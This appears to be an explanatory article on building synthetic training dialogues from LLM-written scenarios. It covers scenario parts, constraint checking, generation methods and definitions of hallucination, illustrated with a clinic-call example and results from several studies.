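# Synthetic training dialogues generated from LLM-written scenarios: controlling hallucination and validating the data with human annotators

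## What synthetic training dialogues are, and why the scenario is written first

A synthetic training dialogue is a conversation that a language model has written and that developers use to train another model. Developers use these dialogues when they want to train a system to handle conversations, such as one that books tickets or fills in a form from a medical consultation, but cannot get enough real conversations.

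A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, a very large set of internal numbers set by training on a large amount of text. The prompt is the text a user supplies, such as an instruction, a question, or a document to continue. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, and Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes it as a way to adapt a pre-trained model to a particular task. It can change all or some of the parameters or, according to the glossary, add new layers on top of the existing ones.

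Much fine-tuning needs labelled examples, each of which pairs an input with the answer the model should learn to give. For a program that fills in medical forms, the input is the transcript of a consultation and the label is the correct form. For a program that monitors a restaurant chatbot, the input might be the last few lines of a chat, and the label might be the number of the house rule the chatbot has just broken, or "none" if it hasn't broken one.

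### Why real conversations are scarce

Kim, Hessel and colleagues (2022) point out that spoken conversation often goes unrecorded, and that privacy and law restrict research on what people do record, such as text messages. Their project, *SODA*, produced about 1.5 million synthetic dialogues of everyday life.

In commercial and medical settings, recordings may exist, but few people are allowed to see them. Lu, Haduong and colleagues (2023), in *Does Collaborative Human-LM Dialogue Generation Help Information Extraction from Human Dialogues?*, had 34 real calls to a car insurer. Private calls like these are expensive to label because the work takes in-house experts. Restrictions are even tighter for the German consultations about HIV and other sexually transmitted infections that Stolte and Fetzer (2026) study in *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity*.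 These conversations are too sensitive to send to an outside service, so a developer cannot use a commercial language model to label them either. Recordings are also scarce in some languages. Gedeon and Mihajlik (2026), in *Efficient ASR Training with Conversations that Never Happened*, had 67 hours of real Hungarian conversation to train a speech recogniser.

A company that wants an assistant for a new booking service has no dialogues with that assistant, because it does not exist yet. Shah, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues (2018) start from this problem in *Building a Conversational Agent Overnight with Dialogue Self-Play*. The usual solution at the time was the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which one paid worker plays the user, another plays the machine, and annotators label the dialogue afterwards. Shah and colleagues object that this is slow and costly, that the labels contain errors, and that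 people chatting freely may never produce some of the situations the assistant has to handle. Rare cases, such as a caller to a clinic who has an unusual allergy, are hard to capture in any collection of real conversations.

Generated text is cheap by comparison. Kim and colleagues put the cost of a dialogue at about two US cents in 2022, and Stolte and Fetzer put theirs at under one cent. In the Hungarian project, a full run of text generation cost between $0.55 and $8.70, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues, however, paid people $18.69 an hour to review and correct what a model wrote, and needed two months to collect 235 dialogues.

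### Two ways to ask for a dialogue

The simplest method is direct generation, in which a model writes a whole conversation in response to one request. In one set-up in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), a study of synthetic counselling dialogues, a model produces every message, with timestamps, in a single call, and only the prompt and the point at which the model stops determine the length. The study also divides the work by speaker in another set-up, where one model writes as a person in crisis, another writes as the counsellor, and the two take turns.

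In scenario-first generation, a model or program first writes a scenario, which is a structured description of the facts, the roles and the requirements the conversation must meet. A model later writes the dialogue from this scenario. In *MultiTalk* (2026), which describes training data for speech models, the first model call sets the cast, the setting, the participants' roles and the broad course of events, and the second writes the whole script within those limits. Gedeon and Mihajlik use less detailed scenarios, which contain a topic and each speaker's age, gender, occupation and role in the conversation.

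Take a telephone call to a clinic. A small scenario for it could look like this:

| Part of the scenario | Content |
|---|---|
| Roles | A patient who calls; a nurse who answers |
| Age | 58 |
| Symptom | Cough |
| Duration | Two days |
| Allergy | Penicillin |
| Constraint | The patient mentions the allergy only if asked |

A model might write six lines of dialogue from this scenario. The nurse picks up and asks, "What can we do for you today?" The patient answers, "I've had this cough for two days now." The nurse asks, "And how old are you?" and the patient says, "Fifty-eight." The nurse asks, "Do you have any allergies to medicines?" and the patient replies, "Yes, penicillin."

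Without a scenario, a model asked only for a realistic call to a clinic could have written an equally fluent dialogue, but the developer would not have known in advance what it should contain.

### What the extra step buys

The first benefit of writing the scenario first is that it supplies the labels. If the aim is to train a model that fills in the clinic's form, the facts in the table already are the form. Stolte and Fetzer build their whole method on this. They generate a valid record and have a second model write the consultation that would have led to it, whereas in ordinary practice somebody completes the record after the conversation. Nobody has to annotate the conversations, and no existing model has to label them. Using an existing model's labels would mostly teach the new model to copy the old one, and it requires an existing model good enough to copy.

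Such a label, though, describes only what the dialogue was intended to contain. Suppose the nurse in the clinic call never asks about allergies and the patient, obeying the constraint, never mentions one. The record still lists a penicillin allergy, and a model trained on the pair learns to fill in an allergy that nobody mentioned.

One can measure how often the intended labels hold. *CONSCENDI* (Sun, Nair and colleagues, 2023) generated conversations in which an assistant for restaurants, buses or flights breaks a stated rule, and others in which it does not. Paid workers then checked the labels on 453 examples, three workers to each, and the majority confirmed the label in 89 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the domain. Some of the remaining tenth may be the workers' mistakes rather than the model's, but the share is still too large to ignore in data whose main attraction is that it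 comes already labelled.

Writing the scenarios first also gives the designer control over coverage, and here the case against direct generation is fairly strong. Sun and colleagues argue that conversations generated without scenarios are likely to leave out the uncommon ways of breaking a rule. For each of their rules, they had a model list ten situations in which an assistant might break it. One rule, for example, forbids the restaurant assistant to give information about promotions, and one situation is a customer asking about coupons. They edited the list by hand, then rotated through it so that every rule received the same number of violations. A designer can add or delete situations in such a list. Similarly, the developer of the clinic data could request two hundred calls with a penicillin allergy and fifty with none.

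Kim and colleagues sampled 100 dialogues from GPT-3.5 with a prompt that said only that two people were having a long conversation, and asked human judges to compare these with dialogues written from a short narrative. The judges found the narrative-based dialogues more specific and more interesting, and those dialogues also scored higher on a measure of vocabulary (68.0 against 63.1). The difference in natural flow was not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 is now old, and the size of the gap may not carry over to current models, but in 2026 Stolte and Fetzer still report that plain prompting yields many small variations of one conversation.

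Stolte and Fetzer's figures suggest that records with different facts do not supply enough variety by themselves, and that a developer has to plan for it. An early batch of 51 dialogues was based on records but had no deliberate variation in speaking style, persona or order of topics. Stolte and Fetzer represented each dialogue as a point in a mathematical space and estimated how many independent directions the points spread over. The early batch scored 9.2, while samples of the same size from a later batch, with the variation added, averaged 23.3. The early batch also used an older form and had longer conversations, so the added variation may not account for the whole difference.

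A scenario also makes it possible to check the dialogue. Suppose the patient in the clinic call also complains of a fever since last night. In a directly generated dialogue, nobody can say whether that is true, because the patient does not exist and nobody specified the patient's condition. With a scenario, the statement can be checked against the table, which lists a cough but no fever. The fever is then unsupported, unless the scenario allows the model to make up further symptoms. In an invented conversation, a hallucination is roughly an unsupported statement of this kind.

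Projects already use scenarios in this way. Kim and colleagues started each dialogue from a small fact about social life and had a model expand it into a narrative, then into a conversation. They had three workers judge each of 100 dialogues, and the workers found the starting fact in 88 percent of them. They then removed dialogues that lacked the triggering event from the full set, a filter they could define only because they had recorded the starting facts.

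### From simulators to language models

Writing the scenario first is a practice that predates LLMs. In the system of Shah and colleagues, a program first sampled a scenario, made up of a user's goals and a profile of the user's habits, such as a tendency to state every preference at once or one at a time. Two simple bots, one for the user and one for the assistant, then exchanged coded moves until the user reached the goal or the dialogue hit a turn limit. This produced an outline in stiff template language, which crowdworkers reworded. For example, an instruction to book a film with a given name, date and number of tickets became "I want to buy 2 tickets for Inside Out for tomorrow."

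Because the new sentence usually meant the same as the old one, the outline's labels still applied. But a worker might turn "between 5pm and 8pm" into "some time in the evening", losing the exact value. Shah and colleagues therefore asked two further workers whether each rewording kept the meaning, and dropped it if either said no. They collected 3,000 dialogues about cinema tickets and restaurant tables. The restaurant dialogues had nearly three times as many distinct pairs of successive moves per turn as an earlier dataset on the same subject. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator produces only the kinds of conversation that somebody has programmed into it, while people talking freely may say things the developer did not expect. But they argue that reliable coverage of the critical cases matters more for a consumer chatbot.

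Rastogi, Zang and colleagues (2019) scaled up the approach in *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents*, with 16,142 training dialogues across 16 domains and more than 200 distinct scenarios. A single crowdworker reworded each dialogue from beginning to end. Workers were instructed to repeat names, dates and similar values exactly, so that a plain text search could find them and no further annotation was needed.

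Researchers then used language models to word the dialogues, and soon to write the scenarios as well. In *SODA* a model wrote both the narrative and the conversation. Lu and colleagues had a model compose the story of a car accident from randomly drawn facts and then write the insurance call piece by piece, and human reviewers edited 58 percent of the turns. Sun and colleagues had models write both scenarios and conversations, while people curated the list of scenarios. By 2026 the two-step pattern was common enough that speech researchers used it with little argument for it. *DuplexDrama* (2026), for example, has a model devise characters and a scenario, generates a script from them, and discards any finished dialogue that fails a quality check.

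The older outlines fixed the content of every turn, and the crowdworkers who reworded them were told to change only the wording. The scenarios now given to models specify much less. The narratives in *SODA* are two or three sentences long, and the model has to turn each one into a conversation of seven or eight turns on average. In the clinic call, the table leaves open how the cough sounds, whether the patient smokes and what the nurse advises. The model has to invent some of these details to write the conversation, but it may also invent details it should not.

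A developer who plans to train on such dialogues needs to find out whether the scenario keeps the model from inventing things and how people can verify that it did.

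## What a scenario contains and how dialogue is generated from it

The table below lists the six parts of the clinic call scenario and what each one determines. A developer can leave several of them out. Scenarios in working projects have more parts, and projects rarely use the same names for them.

| Part | What it settles | In the clinic call |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The facts, in typed fields | Age 58; cough; two days; penicillin allergy |
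| Persona | How a speaker talks and behaves | A patient who feels silly for calling and gives short answers |
| Constraint | A requirement the dialogue must meet | The patient mentions the allergy only if asked |
| Topic plan | Which subjects come up, and in what order | Reason for the call, age, allergies, advice |
| Turn-level plan | What each turn does | Nurse greets; patient names the symptom; nurse asks for the age |
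| Intended label | The answer that goes with the dialogue in training | The completed form |

A typed field accepts only one kind of value, such as a whole number or an item from a fixed list. A program can therefore compare a record field by field with a form that someone fills in from the finished dialogue.

A persona can also contain facts, which can make labels wrong. Suppose the clinic's form has a field for smoking, the field is empty in the record, and the persona describes the patient as a heavy smoker. The patient may then mention smoking, in keeping with the scenario, and the label for that field will be wrong. Facts that the trained model will have to extract belong in the record. A persona is less likely to cause this error if it covers only the patient's manner, such as how forthcoming they are.

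A topic plan leaves more to the model than a turn-level plan does. Under a topic plan, the nurse might ask one question about the cough or five. A turn-level plan also sets the number of questions and leaves little open beyond the wording, like the outlines that Shah and colleagues gave to crowdworkers. A turn-level plan can also record where each value in a turn comes from.

The intended label is often the record itself, but not always. In the restaurant chats of Sun and colleagues, the label is the number of the rule that the assistant breaks, and the restaurant's name does not affect it.

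### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint, such as the number of speakers, is one that a program can test with fixed rules. A soft constraint is one that a person or a model has to judge, because testing it depends on meaning. The terms "hard" and "soft" do not describe how strictly a developer enforces the constraint.

Penzo, Guerini and colleagues (2026) rely mostly on hard constraints in *Don't Stop the Multi-Party!*. They had models write online debates about divisive topics such as the death penalty. Each debate needed four to six speakers, fifteen messages, and a set number of speakers for and against a given statement. Speakers could not address themselves, and nobody outside the speaker list could join halfway. The models wrote each debate as a structured file with the author, addressees and text of every message, so a program could check these requirements by counting and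 matching names.

The program only partly enforced the requirement about stances, because it counted only the stances declared in the speaker list. A speaker listed as "against" could argue in favour for the whole debate and still pass. Penzo and colleagues therefore asked two annotators to rate, from 1 to 5, how well speakers kept to their declared stance in 96 debates that had passed every automatic test. The averages ran from 3.60 to 4.21, depending on the model and the generation method.

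Some projects mainly use soft constraints. *HumanLLM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates scenes in which characters show psychological traits, and pairs each scenario with a short list of expected behaviours. For instance, a character who is assertive but overestimates how closely others are watching should state opinions confidently while worrying about the audience. A model judge marks each item as satisfied, absent or violated. The checklist breaks a broad requirement into smaller ones, though assessing each one still takes judgement.

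The constraint in the clinic call is soft, though it looks hard. A program can easily find the word "penicillin", but it also has to detect whether the nurse had just asked about allergies, and "Anything the doctor should know before prescribing?" is arguably such a question. The developer could harden the constraint with a turn-level plan in which one turn has the code "ask about allergies", and have a program check that this code precedes the answer. As with the declared stances, the program would then be testing the codes rather than the words.

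### A consultation built from a form

Stolte and Fetzer use most of these parts in their German consultations about HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. They designed the form by hand once, and the remaining steps run again for every dialogue.

Stolte and Fetzer based the form on public medical history forms and guidelines, and discussed it with a counsellor at Frankfurt's public health office who holds such consultations. They then wrote it as a schema, a formal description of the fields and the values each may take. The field for condom use, for example, accepts "always", "mostly", "sometimes", "never" or "not discussed". They needed three attempts to find the right level of detail. The first schema had broad fields with a lot of free text, which gave the generating model too much freedom and made its answers impossible to score. The second added confidence values and evidence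 to the entries, and was too complex for the models they ran on their own machines. The final schema has coded fields without confidence values or evidence.

Three special values cover missing information, because a blank would not show why it is missing. A field gets "not discussed" if the topic never comes up, "unknown" if it comes up but nobody gives a clear answer, and "not applicable" if the question makes no sense for this patient. In the clinic call, the allergy field should be "not discussed" if the nurse never asks about allergies, and "unknown" if the patient says "Something made me ill as a child, I forget what".

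The value "not discussed" also affects how the dialogue is written. Stolte and Fetzer instruct the dialogue model to include everything the record contains and not to mention fields with this value. What a consultation skips is therefore decided before the dialogue is written, and the doctor does not have to go through the whole form.

For each dialogue, a program first randomly picks one each of seven conversation types, seven styles, nine broad patient profiles, three levels of health literacy, six conversation structures and five settings. Half the dialogues get one of three dialects, and a fifth open with small talk. The program also picks one of five clinician personas and one of eight patient personas. In one example, a man who has sex with men sees a doctor about an infection for the first time. He has a Berlin accent and hesitates at first, and the doctor is calm and matter-of-fact.

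Next, a language model fills in the form. Stolte and Fetzer used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast model that reliably produced structured output. The model receives the variation settings as input, which makes it less likely to write a record that conflicts with them. A program then rejects any record that does not fit the schema.

A record doesn't set the order of topics, so a planner then does. It uses 15 topic categories, each with certain fields, a priority, and rules about when it should come up. The planner drops categories for which the record has no content and orders the rest, usually about ten. Stolte and Fetzer sampled 50,000 plans and found about 3,800 that differed in the number of topics or in the first five topics.

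Finally, a second model, GPT-5-mini, writes the consultation from the record, the settings, the personas and the topic plan. It may follow the plan's topic order loosely and imply facts instead of stating them. The dialogues average 40 turns. Because different models write the record and the dialogue, the developers can tell which stage introduced an error.

### What the added variation achieved

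The form's fields allow about 8.56 × 10¹⁹ combinations of values. Stolte and Fetzer gave this number little weight and measured the variety of the finished text instead.

For this they used an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They embedded every sentence and averaged the results, so that each dialogue became one point in a space of 1,024 dimensions. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then finds the direction in which the points vary most, the next strongest direction at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction *i* has a variance λᵢ. The participation ratio combines them:

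(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The ratio is the number of equally strong directions that would account for the spread. If two directions have variances of 5 and 5, the ratio is 100/50, or 2. If the variances are 9 and 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

The scores of 9.2 for the early batch and 23.3 for the later one are participation ratios. Stolte and Fetzer calculated the later score by averaging over 200 random samples of 51 from the 401 later dialogues, with an interval of 20.3 to 26.3. The early dialogues were slightly further apart on average than the later ones (0.089 against 0.076), but their lower participation ratio means that they differed in fewer ways.

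For comparison, at the same sample size, a collection of real doctor-patient exchanges scored 24.3, and a set of consultations between clinicians and trained role-players scored 18.3. Dialogue length affects these scores, so they should not be used to rank the collections. With 401 dialogues from each source, the real exchanges scored 53.0 and the synthetic ones 41.5. The synthetic score rose to 59.3 when Stolte and Fetzer cut their dialogues to eight sentences to match the real ones.

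They also tested whether the variety helps in training. They fine-tuned Apertus 8B, an open model, to fill in the form from a dialogue, once on the 51 early dialogues and once on 51 from the later batch. They tested it on hand-corrected transcripts of 28 generated scripts that people had acted out aloud. Without fine-tuning, the model filled in 52.5 percent of the fields correctly. Training on the early batch raised this to 57.5 percent, and training on the later batch raised it to 64.8 percent. The model trained on the later batch did better on 22 of the 28 dialogues.

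The 7.3-point gap has an uncertainty interval of 4.5 to 10.4, which accounts only for chance in the selection of test dialogues. Stolte and Fetzer trained each model once, so nobody knows how much a second run would differ. The test scripts also came from the pipeline with all its variation settings, which may have favoured the model trained on such dialogues. The early batch's older form may also have contributed to the gap.

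Stolte and Fetzer's experiment compares dialogues generated from records alone with dialogues generated from records plus planned variation. The abstract calls the weaker, records-only condition "naive generation", which is easy to misread as generation without a scenario. No condition tested that, so the experiment is decent evidence for planning variety but leaves open how much the record itself contributes.

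### Scenarios from rules, diagnoses and states

A typed form is a natural starting point when the trained model has to fill in a form. In 2023, Sun and colleagues wanted to train a model to detect when an assistant breaks its rules, so they started instead from the rules, seven or eight for each domain. They used GPT-3.5 to list situations for each rule because the stronger GPT-4's situations tended to be too specific to yield a wide range of conversations.

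GPT-4 then wrote a full conversation for each scenario, and Sun and colleagues kept only the last two exchanges, because asking for just two had given less realistic results. They also had GPT-4 replace the assistant's final line with one that obeys the rule. This produced pairs of conversations that are identical up to the last line but have different labels.

To see what the scenarios contributed, the researchers also trained models on violations generated without scenarios. They tested the models on conversations about situations that had not appeared in training. The largest model trained with scenarios labelled 93 to 96 percent of cases correctly, depending on the domain, compared with 77 to 86 percent for its counterpart trained without them. The test conversations also came from scenarios, which favoured the model trained on such data. The language models are also several generations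 old.

For *MedSynth*, Rezaie Mianroodi, Rezaie and colleagues (2025) took the roughly 2,000 most frequent diagnosis codes in a database of US insurance claims and had GPT-4o write five scenarios for each. A scenario has thirteen variables, such as symptoms, medical history, habits, the clinical setting and test results.

GPT-4o also checks each new scenario, using a separate prompt. It compares the scenario with those it has already approved for the same diagnosis and rejects it unless at least four of the thirteen variables differ. It then judges whether the scenario is medically accurate and plausible. Rejected scenarios are returned with feedback. The model writes a doctor's note from each approved scenario, then writes the dialogue from the note.

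Stolte and Fetzer choose their variations in advance, whereas this method removes repeats afterwards. The threshold of four variables is fairly easy to meet. For example, a new scenario would pass if it kept the same story but moved it from a city hospital to a rural clinic, changed the patient's age and turned a first visit into a follow-up.

To test the checker, Rezaie Mianroodi and colleagues generated 246 pairs of notes and dialogues with it and 246 without it. They trained a model on each set, together with some human-made examples, and had a jury of three model judges compare the outputs. The jury preferred the model trained on the checked data in 57.5 percent of cases when the task was to write a note from a dialogue, but preferred the other model in 55 percent when the task was to write a dialogue from a note. If the jury compared 40 pairs of outputs, as the project's human reviewers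 did, the results were 23 to 17 and 22 to 18, which chance could easily produce. The experiment also removed all three tests at once, so the separate effect of the four-variable rule remains unknown.

A broken rule or a diagnosis does little to determine the order of events. That order matters a great deal when the assistant operates software, because some actions are possible only after others. *Turnslide* (Fainman, Kadlecová et al., 2026) plans such conversations with a finite-state machine, which describes a system as a set of states and rules for moving between them.

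One of their examples is a car with three properties: whether the doors are locked, whether someone is pressing the brake pedal, and whether the engine is running. The assistant acts on the car through tools, which are functions it can call. Each tool may have a guard, which is a condition the current state must meet before the call, and transitions, which describe how the call changes the state. Locking the doors and pressing the brake have no guard, but starting the engine requires locked doors and a pressed brake.

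To make a plan, a program starts in some state of the machine, picks at random among the tools whose guards that state satisfies, updates the state, and picks again. If the doors are unlocked and the engine is off, the plan might be "press the brake, lock the doors, start the engine", but it could never be "press the brake, start the engine", because the doors must be locked before the engine starts. Earlier methods often stored only which tool may follow which. They could produce the invalid plan because starting the engine is allowed to follow pressing the brake.

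Even if each permitted tool is equally likely to be picked, some tools are used more than others because the walk visits some states far more often. Fainman and colleagues therefore calculate probabilities that make overall tool use more equal. For a share-trading service, this cut the average deviation from equal use from 42 to 19 percent. The plan also sets the number of turns and adds steps where the assistant must look something up or do a calculation before the next call. A model then generates the whole conversation from a single request.

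They trained two small models on the results and compared them with models trained on unplanned data, which a language model had written from a few seed examples. Across five domains, planning with the state machine raised accuracy by an average of 10.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.6. Planning with a simple graph of which tool follows which raised it by 7.9 points, with a standard error of 3.2. Specifying only the number of turns raised it by 2.9 points, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance.

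Either kind of tool-call plan, combined with the inserted steps, thus gave most of the benefit. The state machine did much better in the trading domain, where models trained on its data got 54.2 percent of whole conversations right, against 41.5 percent for the graph. For file operations, where few actions depend on earlier ones, the graph did slightly better, at 84.5 percent against 80.2 percent.

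A weakness of the method is that a language model builds the machine and nobody checks it. Fainman and colleagues acknowledge that its errors can spread into the data. Their sample prompt for the trading service seems to contain a gap. The walk includes cancelling an order, but the machine tracks only whether the user has logged in and doesn't require that an order exists.

### One pass, turn by turn, or separate agents

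A model can write the whole dialogue from the scenario in one pass, or write one turn at a time, using the conversation so far as input for each turn. A developer can also use a separate agent for each speaker, where each agent is a model with its own prompt that writes only that speaker's turns.

Penzo and colleagues compared writing a whole debate in one pass with writing it turn by turn. They had each of four small open models generate 102,600 debates with each method. The table shows the percentage of debates that met each constraint for the two models that did best.

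| Constraint | Qwen2.5, one pass | Qwen2.5, turn by turn | Llama 3.1, one pass | Llama 3.1, turn by turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid file format | 90.78 | 99.58 | 78.97 | 97.00 |
| Permitted speakers and addressees | 90.72 | 99.52 | 78.91 | 93.49 |
| Number of messages | 90.66 | 99.57 | 78.93 | 70.25 |
| Number of speakers | 39.18 | 99.57 | 29.56 | 97.00 |
| Stances as specified | 22.95 | 84.03 | 19.66 | 96.81 |
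| Every speaker contributes | 84.80 | 90.43 | 72.87 | 95.29 |
| All constraints | 20.32 | 77.72 | 15.16 | 66.52 |

When the models wrote a debate in one pass, they most often got the stances and the number of speakers wrong. Llama 3.1 rarely made either mistake when it wrote turn by turn, and its most common error was then the number of messages. Qwen2.5 still got the stances wrong in about one in six debates written this way.

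The improvement from the turn-by-turn method may come at least partly from planning the speakers first, not just from generating the debate in turns. Before the first message, the procedure asks the model for the speakers one at a time and has it assign each a stance. The two constraints that improved most are the ones this step handles.

The other two models did badly. Writing turn by turn, OLMo 2 met all constraints in 19.39 percent of debates and Ministral in 0.87 percent. Ministral did slightly better writing in one pass, at 4.34 percent. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the method. All four models date from 2024 and have seven or eight billion parameters, so larger and newer models should follow such instructions more reliably.

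Writing debates turn by turn took four to eight times as long as writing them in one pass, with no clear gain in quality among debates that met the constraints. The two annotators rated one-pass debates slightly more natural for both models (4.46 against 4.29 for Llama 3.1, and 4.33 against 4.00 for Qwen2.5). On the other questions, neither method scored consistently higher.

Fainman and colleagues argue that generating each conversation in one pass is more efficient. They compared their method with their own reconstructions of two earlier ones, in which models play the user, the assistant and the tools in turn. The earlier methods needed an average of 34.3 and 107.2 model calls per conversation, while theirs needed one. Using 20 million tokens (the word pieces that models read and write), their method produced 721 conversations, and the earlier ones produced 200 and 109. A small model trained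 on the largest set completed 70.7 percent of test conversations correctly, compared with 63.4 and 53.7 percent for training on the other two.

The test covered only one domain, and because the budgets were equal, the winning model had far more examples. The result supports one-pass writing as good value. The evidence that the individual conversations are better is weaker, although model judges rated them a little higher, at 3.34 out of 5 against 3.03 and 3.04. Fainman and colleagues also discarded only about 2.3 percent of their conversations, but their program checked only for malformed tool calls and duplicate conversations, so this figure does not measure how many conversations followed the plan.

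Using a separate agent for each speaker makes it possible to withhold the parts of the scenario that the speaker should not know. When one model writes the entire clinic call, its input already includes "penicillin", so it may have the nurse promise to avoid penicillin before the patient has mentioned an allergy. If the nurse's agent receives only the form's headings and the patient's agent receives the facts, the nurse has to ask for them.

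Separate user and assistant agents can still have the same information. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *LLM-Driven Multi-Turn Task-Oriented Dialogue Synthesis for Realistic Reasoning*, use one agent for each role. The user agent first works through a series of actions, which become its memory, and then the two agents talk. But in the paper's formulas, both agents receive the complete series of actions, so the assistant has access to what the user has done without being told.

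*Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) properly separates what the simulated user knows from what the assistant knows, though it uses its scenarios to test assistants rather than to produce training data. Each scenario has a fact sheet, in which every fact has an identifier, and an ordered list of what the user will need, which the simulated user works through. The assistant gets the facts, the user's profile and the conversation so far, but never the list, because the test is whether it can anticipate what the user will need next.

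Rezaie Mianroodi and colleagues try to get the same effect with instructions to a single model. Their patients may describe common symptoms but must not use specialist terms or name doses, and examination results must come from the doctor. A doctor who needs the patient's history must first ask for the file. These rules take fewer model calls than separate agents, but they require a model that has read the whole note to write as if it had not. Separate agents avoid this problem, but a nurse who does not know about the allergy may never ask about it. The intended label is then wrong unless someone changes the field to "not discussed".

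### Scenarios that are too vague, too full or contradictory

One way to test whether a scenario constrains the dialogue is to look for an ordinary, fluent dialogue on the same subject that would violate it. "A patient calls a clinic about a cough" constrains very little, because almost any call about a cough satisfies it. Generating a dialogue from this sentence follows the two steps of scenario-first generation, but the developer gains little over asking the model directly for a dialogue about a cough.

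A scenario can also specify one thing precisely and leave everything else open. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a customer asks about coupons, and the assistant recommends an Italian restaurant called La Trattoria and mentions 15 percent off on weekdays. The scenario specifies that the assistant breaks the rule on promotions, so the label can be tested, but the discount cannot, because there is no record for the restaurant. Sun and colleagues therefore left out rules that would need a database, such as one against giving the wrong opening times.

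At the other extreme, a scenario can contain so much detail that the speakers recite it. A patient who opens the clinic call with "I'm 58, I've had a cough for two days and I'm allergic to penicillin" has given the entire record in one sentence. The line also breaks the constraint on the allergy, a constraint included partly to prevent such recitation.

The instructions in *MedSynth* come close to making the dialogue a recitation of the doctor's note. The dialogue must include all the information in the note and keep its key words rather than use synonyms, and the model may copy sentences from the note if it cannot fit everything in otherwise. The dialogues average 1,070 tokens and the notes 621, a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio is about 2.7 in one collection of role-played consultations that Rezaie Mianroodi and colleagues list for comparison, and about 9 in another. Some of the difference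 reflects how people write notes, but the synthetic dialogues clearly have less room for anything besides the facts. They also average 47 turns, although the prompt requires at least 80, which suggests that the model followed the instructions on content better than the one on length.

A model trained on dialogues that recite the form may learn to look for the form's wording, which real patients seldom use. To prevent this, Stolte and Fetzer's pipeline lets a consultation skip topics and lets speakers imply facts.

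Contradictions are harder to spot, because each part of the scenario can be fine on its own. Suppose the developer of the clinic data requires every fact in the record to appear, allows the patient to mention the allergy only if asked, and supplies a strict topic plan without allergies. No dialogue can meet all three requirements. The record itself can also contain contradictions. "Never smoked" and "20 cigarettes a day" are valid entries in separate fields, so a program that checks only the type of each value will accept both.

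Creating the parts of a scenario in order prevents some of these clashes. In Stolte and Fetzer's pipeline, the settings feed into the record and the record determines the topic plan, so the plan must cover every topic that has content in the record. Hu and colleagues run a program on each scenario to check, among other things, that every need refers to facts that exist and that no two needs each require the other to come first. People then review the scenario for factual consistency, which the program cannot establish.

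Wang and colleagues exclude contradictory combinations of traits from their scenarios, but they deliberately keep combinations that are only in tension, such as an assertive character under pressure to conform. A person can be assertive and still feel that pressure, and the dialogue can show the tension between the two.

If a scenario contains two facts that cannot both be true, it is impossible to decide whether a line about them is faithful to the scenario. For example, if the record says that the patient has never smoked and also that they smoke 20 cigarettes a day, the line "I've never smoked" agrees with one field and contradicts the other.

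## What counts as hallucination in an invented conversation

*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination as fabricated, unsupported or incorrect claims that a language model presents as true. The definition suits the paper's subject, models that answer factual questions in Arabic. But it would cover almost every line of a synthetic dialogue, because the people and events are invented. In the clinic call, for example, the patient, the cough and the allergy are all made up.

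The term "hallucination" is useful only once someone has decided what the dialogue must agree with. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that this holds for any text. In their example, a model is given a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who tests general knowledge might not, because it is true.

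Liu and colleagues ask anyone who measures hallucination to state the reference world that defines what is true, the part of that world available to the model, and a policy for resolving conflicts between sources. These determine whether each claim in a text is true, false or unknown, and the text contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

### Three things a dialogue can disagree with

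A synthetic dialogue can contradict its scenario, its own earlier turns, or the real world. The scenario determines the facts about the invented people, such as the patient's age, while general facts, such as which drugs are penicillins, must match the real world.

Earlier turns matter because the model has to make up some details, and the rest of the conversation must be consistent with them. If the scenario doesn't specify who the patient lives with, the patient may say "I live alone." If the patient later says "My husband hears me coughing all night," the two lines contradict each other, although neither contradicts the scenario.

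The developer also needs a policy for cases where the scenario conflicts with real-world facts. For the clinic data, it makes sense to follow the scenario on the patient's circumstances and real-world facts on medicine. For dialogues in a fantasy game, the developer could follow the scenario on medicine too.

### Contradiction, invention and omission

A hallucination in a synthetic dialogue is a statement that contradicts the scenario, an earlier turn or the real world, or one that the scenario neither contains nor permits. Falsehoods that the scenario calls for, such as a patient's lie, do not count.

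Suppose the record lists a penicillin allergy, but when the nurse asks about allergies, the patient answers, "Only to sulfa drugs." This is a contradiction, because penicillin is not a sulfa drug. The answer "Penicillin and sulfa drugs" is a contradiction if the record lists every allergy the patient has, but an unsupported statement if the list may be incomplete. *PatientHub* (2026), a framework for simulated therapy patients, uses a strict rule to compare two versions of a patient profile. It counts a contradiction only where the source explicitly asserts the opposite, so under this rule the extra allergy would be unsupported.

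Suppose the patient says, "My daughter told me to ring," but the scenario mentions no daughter. Whether this is an unsupported statement or a permitted invention depends on what the scenario lets the model make up, which varies widely between projects.

In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play patients from scripts based on earlier role-played consultations. The scripts show when the model may invent an answer. It makes up a suitable one if an entry is marked "unknown to the transcript", but has the patient say they do not know if the entry is marked "unknown to the patient".

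*DIPSY* (2026) instructs simulated psychiatric patients not to add clinical facts, such as medications, dates and test results, to the information they are given. This rule would probably allow the invented daughter, but it would forbid the invented sulfa allergy. *MoBayes* (2026) tells simulated patients to express uncertainty about anything their profile does not list, but the models sometimes inferred a plausible answer from the rest of the profile instead.

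Stolte and Fetzer forbid any mention of a field marked "not discussed", so even a harmless remark can be an error. If the clinic's form had a field for children marked this way, mentioning the daughter would be an error. This rule is stricter than leaving the subject open, and it keeps the label accurate. A good general rule is to let the model invent any detail the form has no field for.

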